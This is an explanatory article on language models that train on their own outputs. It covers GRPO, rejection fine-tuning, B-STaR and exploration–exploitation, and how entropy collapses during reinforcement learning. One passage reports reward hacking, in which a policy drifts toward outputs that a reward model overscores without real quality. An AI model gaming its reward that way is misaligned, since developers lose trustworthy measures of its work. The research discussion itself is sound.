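# Self-improving AI systems and the exploration–exploitation trade-off in learning from self-generated data

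## What does it mean for an AI system to learn from its own output?

In the most common use of the phrase, a self-improving AI system is a model that trains on its own output. The model writes answers to problems, some procedure scores them, and a training step makes the high-scoring answers more likely next time. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions instead of copying examples. Developers now apply it widely to large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. It appeals to them partly because people who can write good solutions to hard mathematics problems are scarce and expensive, while a model can write thousands of solutions overnight. For some kinds of problem, a short program can then check which solutions reached the right answer.

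A model that learns from its own output can only train on what it happens to try, so it has to keep trying unfamiliar things (exploration). Yet every training step pushes it towards whatever has already worked (exploitation).

### The model as a policy

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a complete output $y$ of $T$ tokens, given a problem $x$, is therefore a product:

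$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before position $t$, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, a policy is any rule that gives a probability to each possible action in a situation. A language model is a policy if we treat the problem as the situation and the whole answer as the action. A rollout is one complete answer drawn from the policy, and the base model is the model before reinforcement learning begins.

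Two rollouts for the same problem usually differ because the model draws each token at random. A setting called temperature controls how much they differ. Raising it makes the token probabilities more even, while lowering it concentrates them on the most likely tokens.

### One round of the loop

*B-STAR* (Zeng, Huang et al., 2024) divides a round into generating, rewarding and improving. Suppose the problem is to find the remainder when $7^{100}$ is divided by 5. The model produces eight rollouts, each with a few hundred tokens of working followed by a number. Two end in 1, which is correct, and six end in something else. A script compares each final number with the stored answer and gives the correct rollouts a reward of 1 and the others 0. The update then shifts $\theta$ to make text like the two correct solutions more probable. The next time the model attempts this problem, three or four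 rollouts in eight may be correct.

A training run can use millions of the model's own outputs. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that each training step for DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, which is about 5.3 million rollouts over 10,400 steps.

The script in the example is a verifier, which is a procedure that checks an output against something outside the model, such as a known answer, a set of unit tests for a program, or a proof checker. Training on a verifier's scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Developers can instead use a reward model, a second neural network that has learned from examples to predict how good an output is. They rely on reward models for tasks such as writing a helpful letter of complaint, where no short script can recognise a good output. But a reward model's score is a prediction, and a policy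 under training may drift towards outputs whose scores are too high. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for R1-Zero because it had found them prone to reward hacking (high scores without the quality that the score should measure) in large-scale training.

Verifiers can also miss errors. A script that checks only the final number will pass a solution that reached it by faulty reasoning. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reserves the word "verifier" for evaluators with soundness guarantees. A proof checker meets that definition, while answer matching provides assurance only about the final answer.

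### Rejection fine-tuning

The simplest update discards the rollouts that fail and trains on the rest, just as if a person had written them. This is rejection fine-tuning. In symbols, training maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that produced the rollouts and $r$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The zeros remove the failures from the sum, and what remains is ordinary training on example texts.

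Self-training also depends on practical choices, such as how many solutions to keep per problem and which model to start from in each round. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) sampled 32 solutions for each mathematics problem and 64 for each programming problem, but kept at most ten per problem. Without the cap, a problem the model solved in 30 of 32 attempts would add 30 solutions to the training set, while a hard one might add only one, so the model would mostly practise what it could already do. They also restarted from the base model in every round instead of continuing from the last round's model. In their comparison on code, restarting gave similar results on the training task and clearly better ones on a different programming benchmark. Zeng and colleagues object that restarting does not scale to large datasets, and prefer to train continuously and sample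 often from the current model.

### Policy gradients and the GRPO advantage

Rejection fine-tuning makes no use of the six wrong answers. Policy-gradient methods do, by giving every rollout a weight that can be negative:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\, A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make $y$ more probable. The update moves them in that direction if the weight $A$ is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. If $A$ is the 0-or-1 reward, failed outputs contribute nothing to the update, which is then rejection fine-tuning again. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out this connection for their own method in *STaR*.

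The weight that policy-gradient methods generally use is the advantage: how much better the rollout scored than the average expected for that problem. A correct answer to a problem that the model solves 95% of the time carries little news. A correct answer to one it solves 5% of the time carries a lot. The question is where the expected score comes from. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a separate network to predict it, usually about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of $G$ rollouts for one problem and compares them with each other:

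$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group.

Take the eight rollouts from before, with rewards 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25, so each right answer lies 0.75 above it and each wrong answer 0.25 below. The standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.75^2 + 6 \times 0.25^2}{8}} \approx 0.433$$

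which gives the right answers an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and the wrong ones $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. (Software that divides by 7 instead of 8 when it estimates the standard deviation gets +1.62 and −0.54.) The two large pushes up balance the six small pushes down.

More generally, if a share $p$ of the group is right, each right answer gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. In a group of eight, a lone success gets +2.65 and a lone failure gets −2.65, so the rarer a result is in the group, the more each instance of it moves the model.

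If all eight answers are right, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and so is the standard deviation. Implementations commonly add a tiny constant to the denominator so that the result is zero rather than undefined. The same happens if all eight are wrong. In both cases the model learns nothing from the rewards, although the rollouts take as much computing as any others. This waste is serious on hard problems. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of 16 contains no success about 85% of the time ($0.99^{16} \approx 0.85$). Rejection fine-tuning also gets no training data from a group without a success, though it does train on groups that are entirely right. R1-Zero's reward included points for laying out the answer in the required format, so sixteen wrong answers could still differ in score, and the model could learn about layout from them.

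The full GRPO objective puts two restraints around the advantage:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the rollout's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. The two differ because sampling is slow, so developers use each batch for several updates, and the policy changes with each one. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and made 16 updates from them. Clipping removes the incentive to raise a good rollout's probability once the ratio passes $1+\varepsilon$, or to lower a bad one's once it falls below $1-\varepsilon$. The last term penalises KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probability distribution is from that of a fixed reference copy. For R1-Zero,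 the penalty was light ($\beta = 0.001$), and DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the policy changed more than how far it moved in total.

When the score depends only on the final answer, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so training also reinforces any pointless detour in a correct solution.

*DeepSeekMath* compared rejection fine-tuning with GRPO on a 1.3-billion-parameter model and two mathematics benchmarks. Rejection fine-tuning worked better with rollouts from the current model than with rollouts from the starting model, with the gap opening late in training, and GRPO beat both versions. The paper attributes GRPO's advantage to its ability to make wrong answers less likely and to scale each update by the reward. That may well be right, but the GRPO runs took their scores from a trained reward model while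 the others used answer matching, so the comparison changed both the training method and the scoring.

### Measuring success and variety: pass@k and policy entropy

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled attempts is correct. If a model solves a given problem with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$, and pass@k averages this over the problems. Since nobody knows $p$ exactly, evaluators draw $n$ rollouts, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of $k$ among them includes a success:

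$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With $n=8$ and $c=2$, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is $1 - 15/70 \approx 0.79$.

The choice of $k$ can reverse the ranking of two models on pass@$k$. Imagine one model that has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a test on each attempt, and another that always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the rest. On pass@1, the second model scores higher, 30% to 10%. On pass@64, it still scores 30%, while the first scores 99.9%.

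Policy entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible outputs. For a whole output it is

$$H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big) = -\sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The sum runs over every possible text, which no computer can enumerate, so researchers instead compute the entropy over the vocabulary at each token position and average it along sampled rollouts. If four tokens are equally likely at some position, the entropy there is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. If one token has probability 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, it is about 0.17. A policy with entropy near zero writes almost the same answer every time, so drawing 64 rollouts from it is little better than drawing one. A policy with high entropy may still be phrasing the same wrong idea in many ways, which is a reason to track pass@k as well.

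### From AlphaZero to R1-Zero

The loop predates its use on language models. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave a program called AlphaZero the rules of chess, shogi and Go, but no human games. Its neural network started from random parameters. For each move, a tree search simulated many continuations, guided by the network's move probabilities and its estimates of who was winning, and returned improved move probabilities. The program played both sides this way until the game ended, and the rules determined the result, scored as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. Training then brought the network's move probabilities closer to those of the search, and its estimates closer to the actual results. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training,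 and the finished version lost none of 100 games against it. Expert iteration, a method from the same year, follows the same general pattern. As Singh and colleagues describe it, a search improves on the current policy, and the policy then learns to imitate the result. The search gives the network something better than its own first guess to copy, whereas most language-model versions have only repeated sampling and a filter.

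Zelikman and colleagues applied the loop to written reasoning in STaR, the "Self-Taught Reasoner". They started with 9,741 common-sense questions with answers, and ten explanations written by people. A model with 6 billion parameters generated the rest of the explanations, and the researchers kept those that led to the right answer, trained the model on them, and repeated the process. The model scored 72.5% on a test of such questions, against 73.0% for a model thirty times larger that had been trained to give the answers directly. The loop stalled once the model stopped solving new problems, because it learned nothing from the ones it failed. The researchers therefore showed the model the correct answer, asked for an explanation, and trained it on the explanation with the hint deleted. Singh and colleagues later tried this in preliminary experiments and got many more solutions that had the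 right answer but wrong reasoning.

ReST (Reinforced Self-Training), from 2023, trained on a mix of human-written and model-generated outputs. Singh and colleagues' variant, ReST-EM, used only model-generated solutions. People supplied just the problems, which were 7,500 competition mathematics problems with answers and 2,342 programming problems with tests. In their most careful comparison, Singh and colleagues trained on either a human or a model-written solution to each of about 5,000 mathematics questions. The model-written solutions gave the better result, perhaps, they suggest, because they are closer to what the model would write anyway. Three rounds of generation and training reached 41.9% on the mathematics test, compared with 40.3% for one round with three times as many samples. But in programming, the second round lowered test scores while training scores kept rising, a sign of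 overfitting to a small set of problems.

To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to a base model, without first training it on human demonstrations. People supplied questions with checkable answers, the scoring rules and a short template telling the model to reason before answering, and the model generated all the reasoning. Its average score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew longer throughout training without any instruction to write more. The "Zero" echoes AlphaZero, but AlphaZero started from random play, whereas R1-Zero started from a model already trained on an enormous quantity of human text, much of it mathematics and code. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this exposure enabled the base model to produce plausible candidate solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

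### Three senses of "self-improving"

None of these systems improved without outside help, and the usual definitions of self-improvement do not require them to. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) requires that the loop run without continuing human annotation or correction, and that each round build on the results of earlier ones. It allows outside verifiers, reward models and even teacher models. Chen and colleagues reasonably complain that the field uses the same terms for very different ambitions, at least three of which are worth distinguishing.

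A system can learn from its own outputs while people choose the problems, the scorer and the training method. STaR, ReST-EM and R1-Zero all work this way, and most of the evidence about self-improvement concerns systems like them.

A system can also set its own tasks, with one role (the proposer) writing problems and another (the solver) attempting them. AlphaZero is a partial example. It trained only on positions from its own play, against an opponent that improved as it did, but the game stayed the same.

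A system can also become better at improving itself by rewriting its own code, changing its training method or revising the standard that scores it. This is called recursive self-improvement. Chen and colleagues' main distinction is similar. They separate improvement against a fixed external evaluator from open-ended improvement that also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement. A system can succeed in the ordinary loop without doing any of this. R1-Zero became far better at competition mathematics over 10,400 steps of GRPO without altering GRPO, and DeepSeek, not the model, doubled the limit on the length of its answers at around step 8,200.

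## What are exploration and exploitation when a model writes its own training data?

The standard form of the trade-off between exploration and exploitation is the multi-armed bandit problem, named after "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler with a limited number of coins faces several slot machines, each of which pays out at its own unknown rate. The gambler exploits by playing the machine that has paid best so far, and explores by trying another, which will probably pay less but may turn out to be better.

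Under the simplest strategy, epsilon-greedy choice, the gambler usually plays the machine with the best average, but plays a random one with a small probability ε, say one time in ten. This wastes coins on machines that have already proved bad. Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods direct exploration towards the machines the gambler knows least about. A common version picks the machine $a$ with the highest value of

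$$\bar r_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_a}}$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the machine's average payout so far, $n_a$ is the number of times the gambler has played it, and $t$ is the total number of plays. Suppose one machine has averaged 0.6 over 100 plays and another 0.5 over four. The formula gives 0.6 + 0.30 for the familiar machine and 0.5 + 1.52 for the other, so the gambler tries the other. Its bonus shrinks with every play, and if it really is worse, the gambler soon goes back.

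### From slot machines to text

Neither method transfers directly to a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{2500}$ possible answers of 500 tokens, and UCB would have to try each of them at least once. If epsilon-greedy replaced one token in a hundred with a random one, a 500-token solution would contain about five random tokens, and few calculations would still be correct.

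Developers therefore leave exploration mostly to the model's own probabilities, so what it tries depends largely on the approaches the base model already favors. For example, a geometry problem might have a neat solution by symmetry, but the model might start 99.9% of its attempts by setting up coordinates and only the remaining 0.1% with symmetry. In 32 rollouts, it would have about a 3% chance of trying symmetry at least once.

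The model's rollouts also become its later training data. If the coordinate method sometimes works, the update makes it more common and may make the symmetry argument rarer still. A slot machine stays the same while a gambler ignores it, but a neglected approach can become so rare that the model no longer produces it in any realistic number of attempts. At the extreme, nearly all of the model's rollouts look alike, which researchers call entropy collapse. A wrong rollout does less harm than a losing bet, however, because it wastes only computing time, provided the scorer recognises that it is wrong.

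The usual control over exploration is the sampling temperature, $\tau$. The model gives every token $v$ a raw score $z_v$, and the sampling program turns these scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/\tau)}$$

Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% at $\tau = 1$. At $\tau = 0.5$, the rarest comes up about once in 8,000 draws, and at $\tau = 1.1$ about once in 70. But temperature acts on one token at a time, and raising it makes unlikely tokens more likely whether or not they are sensible. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that temperature does not systematically produce deep or structural exploration, such as a switch from coordinates to symmetry.

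### B-STaR's two measurements

Earlier self-training methods tended to stop improving after three to five rounds. To find out why, Zeng and colleagues measured exploration and exploitation separately, then used the results to build a method called B-STaR (Balanced Self-Taught Reasoner).

B-STaR defines exploration as the model's ability to produce several correct and distinct answers, and measures it with Pass@K-S, the share of problems for which $K$ rollouts include at least $S$ different correct solutions. Ordinary pass@k is the case $S = 1$, which a single lucky guess can satisfy. B-STaR defines exploitation as the reward's ability to pick out the good answers, and measures it with Reward@K-S, the share of problems for which the $S$ highest-scoring rollouts are all correct. If 32 rollouts include five different correct solutions, but one of the four rollouts with the highest rewards is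 wrong, the problem counts towards Pass@32-4 but not Reward@32-4.

Exploitation in this sense differs from exploitation in the bandit problem, where the gambler chooses to exploit and can't use the same coin to explore. Zeng and colleagues use the word for a property of the scorer, which can improve at the same time as exploration. The two conflict only indirectly, because at high temperatures the model writes stranger text, which a reward model may misjudge if its training data contained nothing like it. The training step is the part of the loop closest to the gambler's exploitation.

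For their case study, the researchers first trained Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, for one pass over solutions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. They then ran nine rounds of 500 training steps each. At the start of each round, the current model wrote 32 solutions per problem at a temperature of 1.0, and the researchers filtered these and trained the model on the ones they kept. This method is called online rejection fine-tuning. It is "online" because every round samples from the latest model and continues the same optimisation.

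One run kept all solutions with the right final answer. Another also used a process reward model, which rates each step of a solution. The lowest rating, on a scale from −1 to 1, became the rating $r_{\text{PRM}}$ of the whole solution, and the total reward was

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{answer correct}] + r_{\text{PRM}}$$

The model trained on solutions with a total score above 0. The formula gives correct solutions scores between 0 and 2 and incorrect ones scores between −1 and 1, so nearly every correct solution passes, along with any incorrect one whose steps are all rated above 0.

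With answer matching alone, the variety of equations in the model's correct solutions fell steeply, and Pass@K-S rose at first and then declined. The loss of variety also showed in the final scores from the main experiments, which used 64 samples per problem. With one attempt per problem, the self-trained model solved 23.0% of the MATH test, compared with 17.0% for a model trained only on the dataset's solutions. With 32 attempts, the self-trained model solved 57.2% and the other model 60.8%, so self-training had made the model more reliable on a narrower set of problems.

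Adding the process reward model preserved the variety and raised the 32-attempt score to 62.6%. Zeng and colleagues argue that filtering on the answer alone favours solutions that all reason the same way, while step ratings pick out good solutions of different kinds. That is possible, but a threshold of 0 removes hardly any correct solutions, so some of the extra variety may have come from incorrect solutions that passed.

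Zeng and colleagues report in their abstract that exploitation weakened too, and in the ICLR conference version they attribute this to a shift in distribution away from the original policy. Their MATH results do not show exploitation weakening. Reward@K-S rose on MATH throughout training, which they suggest may be because the model was training on MATH problems. But their appendix also describes further gains from the reward model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that was not in the training data. It mentions no decline there, though one might expect a decline if training on MATH problems explains the rise on MATH. A fixed reward model could well become less accurate as the policy moves away from the solutions the reward model was trained on, but the evidence that exploitation fell is much weaker than the evidence that exploration did.

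### The balance score

B-STaR changes two settings between rounds: the sampling temperature, and the reward threshold that a solution must exceed to enter the training set. To compare settings, Zeng and colleagues compute a balance score for each problem:

$$bs = \min\left(\frac{n'}{n^*},\, 1\right) \cdot \frac{n'}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of solutions that pass the filter, $n'$ is the number of distinct correct solutions among them, and $n^*$ is the number of correct solutions wanted per problem. The first factor rewards having enough good material and the second rewards having little bad material mixed in. Take $n^* = 8$:

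- If two solutions pass and both are correct, the score is $2/8 \times 2/2 = 0.25$. The data are clean, but there are too few of them.
- If 64 pass and 16 are correct, the score is $1 \times 16/64 = 0.25$. There are plenty of correct solutions, but they make up only a quarter of the training data.
- If 15 pass and 12 are correct, the score is $1 \times 12/15 = 0.8$.

The cap at 1 stops easy problems from dominating, since the score gives no credit for more correct solutions than a problem needs. The researchers set $n^*$ without tuning, by dividing the number of training samples they wanted per round by the number of problems and rounding up. This gives 6 in their mathematics experiments (67,500 samples for 11,500 problems).

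The formula requires known answers to count $n'$. Problems that the model fails at every temperature most need exploration, but the formula gives no guidance on them because they score zero whatever the setting.

Before each round, B-STaR tests temperatures from 0.5 to 1.2 and thresholds from −1 to 1, both in steps of 0.1, on 600 training problems. It then applies the pair with the highest average balance score to the whole training set. Zeng and colleagues call the extra computation negligible, but it seems substantial unless the trial sets of rollouts are much smaller than those in the round itself. Thresholds can share rollouts, but each temperature needs new ones, so testing eight temperatures on 600 problems takes 4,800 sets, compared with 11,500 for the round.

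In the mathematics run, the chosen temperatures were 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.1, and the average balance score rose from 0.470 to 0.679. The temperature mostly rose, whereas the usual practice in reinforcement learning, as *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (Dang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes it, is to reduce ε or the temperature as training goes on. Reducing it suits the gambler, who has less left to learn about the machines over time. In self-training, a weak model needs cautious sampling at first to produce any correct solutions. Later it produces plenty, and the difficulty is keeping them different. A search with finer steps was more erratic, dropping back to 0.85 in the sixth round, but ended with a balance score of 0.684, so the exact path probably matters little.

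The threshold was 0 in the first round and −0.1 in every later round. Zeng and colleagues interpret this as a stronger model needing less strict filtering. That is hard to reconcile with the reward formula, because nearly every correct solution already passes at 0, so a lower threshold should mostly let in wrong ones.

### How much did balancing help?

The scores in the table below are for Mistral-7B. The one-attempt scores come from greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

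| Method | GSM8K, one attempt | MATH, one attempt | MATH, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the dataset's solutions only | 36.6% | 17.0% | 60.8% |
| Online rejection fine-tuning, answer matching | 44.0% | 23.0% | 57.2% |
| Online rejection fine-tuning with reward model | 46.8% | 23.2% | 62.6% |
| B-STaR | 53.8% | 27.8% | 67.2% |

B-STaR beat online rejection fine-tuning on both tests, and its 32-attempt score on MATH rose above that of the model that had never trained on its own output. It also scored higher on multiple-choice science questions (73.0% against 71.2%) and programming problems (19.6% against 17.3%). The programming experiment used Llama-3-8B instead of Mistral-7B, which did poorly at coding. Neither experiment had a reward model, so B-STaR varied only the temperature. The programming comparison was not quite fair, because the baselines sampled at a fixed temperature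 of 0.4 while B-STaR could go up to 1.1.

Zeng and colleagues also adjusted one setting at a time. On GSM8K, adjusting only the temperature gave 53.1%, nearly the full gain, while adjusting only the threshold gave 49.1%. On MATH, temperature alone gave 25.0% and the threshold alone gave 24.6%, while adjusting both gave 27.8%. But the MATH test had just 500 problems, so the full gain of 4.6 points is 23 problems. The single-setting gains are only nine and seven problems, which could easily be chance. The GSM8K test has over 1,300 problems, so the seven-point gain on it is more convincing.

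The researchers tested whether B-STaR needed its schedule or had merely found better settings. They ran online rejection fine-tuning with B-STaR's final settings throughout, a temperature of 1.1 and a threshold of −0.1. It scored 40.4% on GSM8K and 18.2% on MATH, well below the 46.8% and 23.2% of the default settings. A search over 20 fixed combinations found some better than the default but none as good as B-STaR. This is good evidence that the right temperature depends on the stage of training. Yet the final settings differ from the defaults by only 0.1 each, which is a small change to cause a drop of five or six points. Either the method is very sensitive to its settings or results vary considerably between runs, and we can't tell which from one score per setting.

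The advantage was also smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, a stronger model than Mistral-7B. B-STaR scored 61.6% on GSM8K and 29.2% on MATH, while the best competing methods scored 60.2% and 28.2%. Both models are small and old by current standards, and the advantage may shrink further on a model that already solves most of MATH before this training.

### Adaptive schedules since B-STaR

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), an overlapping group, found the same problem in models that answer questions about images. In *Diving into Self-Evolving Training for Multimodal Reasoning*, they traced the stalling of their loop to shrinking exploration and also adjusted the temperature automatically. Their experiments suggest that discarding wrong answers and then keeping the two correct solutions the reward model rates highest for each problem works better than applying a threshold to the ratings. Accuracy on a test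 from outside the training data rose from 57.2% to 59.2% with this method, but only to 57.5% with a threshold, which tended to keep or reject all of a problem's solutions together and so reduced variety. Keeping two correct solutions at random lowered accuracy to 55.5%, so the ratings did help.

Dang and colleagues' method, TAMPO, chooses a sampling temperature without the extra rollouts that B-STaR's trial sampling needs. A rollout made up almost entirely of the model's most likely tokens is most probable at a low temperature, while one with several unlikely tokens is most probable at a higher one. After each batch, TAMPO computes how probable each rollout would have been at every candidate temperature, normalises these values, and multiplies them by the rollout's advantage. It uses the results to give more weight to temperatures that favour successful rollouts and less to those that favour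 failures, then draws the next temperature according to the weights.

Other researchers vary the temperature within a single answer. *Let it Calm* (2025) starts each answer at a high temperature and lowers it as the answer goes on, on the grounds that the model is least certain at the beginning, where a different choice can lead to a different solution. In *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model learns the schedule. Before each token, a small added network uses the model's internal state to decide whether to change the temperature and, if so, to what value. GRPO trains this network on the same rewards as the model. The network learned to raise the temperature in uncertain stretches of reasoning and to lower it for arithmetic and final answers.

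Zhou and colleagues compared these approaches on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, using GRPO for all training. The figures are average accuracy per attempt over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Temperature during training | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.6 | 27.7% | 37.6% |
| Fixed at 1.0 | 28.9% | 38.5% |
| Fixed at 1.2 | 29.4% | 39.6% |
| Chosen for each batch (Dang and colleagues) | 28.3% | 38.8% |
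| Falling within each answer (*Let it Calm*) | 29.4% | 39.7% |
| Learned for each token (Zhou and colleagues) | 30.5% | 40.9% |

A fixed temperature of 1.2 did better than TAMPO and about as well as the falling schedule, although Dang and colleagues reported that TAMPO beat fixed temperatures in their tests. The learned schedule scored highest, by little more than a point. Its lead looks larger when the 4B model has eight attempts per problem, where it averaged 73.5% over three benchmarks, compared with 68.2% for the fixed 1.2. But most of that difference comes from solving three more problems on a 30-problem test and two more on a 40-problem test.

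A constant high temperature worked well here but badly in B-STaR. One likely reason is that GRPO trains the model away from wrong answers, so generating many of them does limited harm, whereas B-STaR's filter let some into the training set as examples to imitate. The Qwen3 models are also much stronger at mathematics than Mistral-7B, so they had less need to start at a low temperature. A developer using GRPO on a capable model may get most of the benefit by trying a few fixed temperatures.

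*TGRL* (2026) uses temperature to measure whether exploration increases reward. For each problem, it samples one group of rollouts at a low temperature and another at a high one, and treats the difference in their rewards as the gain from exploring. It then assigns this gain to the tokens whose probabilities change most between the two temperatures. The experiments include Qwen3-32B, a far larger model than B-STaR's, and the paper concludes that more random sampling alone does not explain the improvement.

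A developer can also change which problems the model practises. Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) observe that choosing problems at random trains the model too much on those it already solves and too little on hard ones. Their method, *AdaSTaR*, adjusts the selection as training proceeds. B-STaR's balance score cannot shift practice from one problem to another, because it sets one temperature for every problem in the round.

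## Why does exploration shrink during training, and what keeps it up?

A temperature schedule changes which rollouts a model produces, but the training step that follows still favours solutions that were already common over rarer ones that are just as correct.

### A worked case

Suppose a model answers a problem in one of three ways. Solution A is correct and has a probability of 0.5, solution B is also correct but has a probability of 0.1, and solution C is wrong and has a probability of 0.4. A verifier gives A and B a reward of 1 and C a reward of 0, so the average reward is 0.6. A and B each have an advantage of +0.4, and C has an advantage of −0.6. (GRPO would also divide by the standard deviation, which scales all three by the same factor.)

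For simplicity, suppose each solution has a single raw score, or logit, as a token does. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive how far one policy-gradient step moves the logit $z_a$ of an action $a$ on average:

$$\Delta z_a = \eta\, \pi(a)\, A(a)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\pi(a)$ is the action's probability, and $A(a)$ is its advantage. The probability appears because the model can reinforce only the solutions it produces.

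| Solution | Correct? | Probability | Advantage | Average push on the logit (η = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.5 | +0.4 | +0.20 |
| B | yes | 0.1 | +0.4 | +0.04 |
| C | no | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.24 |

A gets five times the push that B gets. After one step of size 1, the probabilities are 0.593 for A, 0.101 for B and 0.306 for C. B's probability has risen slightly as C's has fallen, but A is now 5.9 times as likely as B, up from five times. If we keep taking small steps until the model is right 99% of the time, A reaches 96% and B falls below 3%, losing most of its probability even though the verifier accepted it every time.

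Real training uses samples, so chance also matters. A group of eight rollouts contains no B about 43% of the time ($0.9^8$). When that happens, B's logit doesn't change, while A's usually rises.

### The covariance rule

Cui and colleagues also give the general result. For a small step, the entropy changes by approximately

$$\Delta \mathcal{H} \approx -\,\text{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(a),\ \Delta z_a\big) = -\,\eta\, \text{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(a),\ \pi(a)\, A(a)\big)$$

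If the more likely actions are the ones whose logits rise most, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. In the worked case, the covariance is about 0.017. If B were the only correct solution, the covariance would be about −0.019 and entropy would rise, because training would move probability from common solutions to a rare one.

In practice the covariance is usually positive because base models are fairly well calibrated, so their confident answers tend to be right. Cui and colleagues tracked the covariance during GRPO training of the open model Qwen2.5-7B. It stayed positive throughout, was largest early on, and was larger for easy problems than for hard ones. So training on problems the model can already solve reduces its exploration the most.

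The derivation assumes that training can adjust each logit separately, but in a real network all the logits depend on the same parameters. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, compared predicted and observed entropy changes between saved checkpoints of 11 training runs. The formula predicted the direction correctly in 42 of 44 cases and the size closely. But they calculated the predictions from the observed logit changes, so their test confirms only the first half of the formula, which is close to a mathematical identity. The evidence that advantages produce those logit changes comes from Cui and colleagues, who found that covariance matched entropy loss in their own run.

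Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, found that software details also affect how much entropy falls. In their experiments, GRPO lost nearly 90% of its entropy with several updates per batch, while RLOO, a similar method run with one update per batch, lost considerably less.

Petrenko and colleagues also traced some of the entropy loss to rounding. Common training software rounds log-probabilities to 16 bits before it computes the ratio between a token's new and old probability. The rounding errors go both ways, but exponentiating them makes the ratio too high on average. Tokens whose probability is rising then reach GRPO's upper clipping limit too early, and tokens whose probability is falling reach the lower limit too late. Both effects reduce entropy. When Petrenko and colleagues corrected the rounding and switched to a more precise 16-bit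 format, one method's entropy rose instead of collapsing. Rounding may therefore have caused some of the collapses in earlier papers.

### Does entropy limit performance?

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. They did nothing to preserve entropy. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the performance gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. More than 90% of both came in the first 800 steps, so the last two-thirds of training improved performance very little.

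They found that a simple curve linked validation performance $R$ to entropy:

$$R = -a\, e^{\mathcal{H}} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. Performance reaches a ceiling of $b - a$ when entropy reaches zero, so a model with entropy $\mathcal{H}$ left can gain at most $a(e^{\mathcal{H}} - 1)$ more. This limit is about $0.65a$ at an entropy of 0.5 and about $0.11a$ at 0.1. Cui and colleagues describe this as trading entropy for reward.

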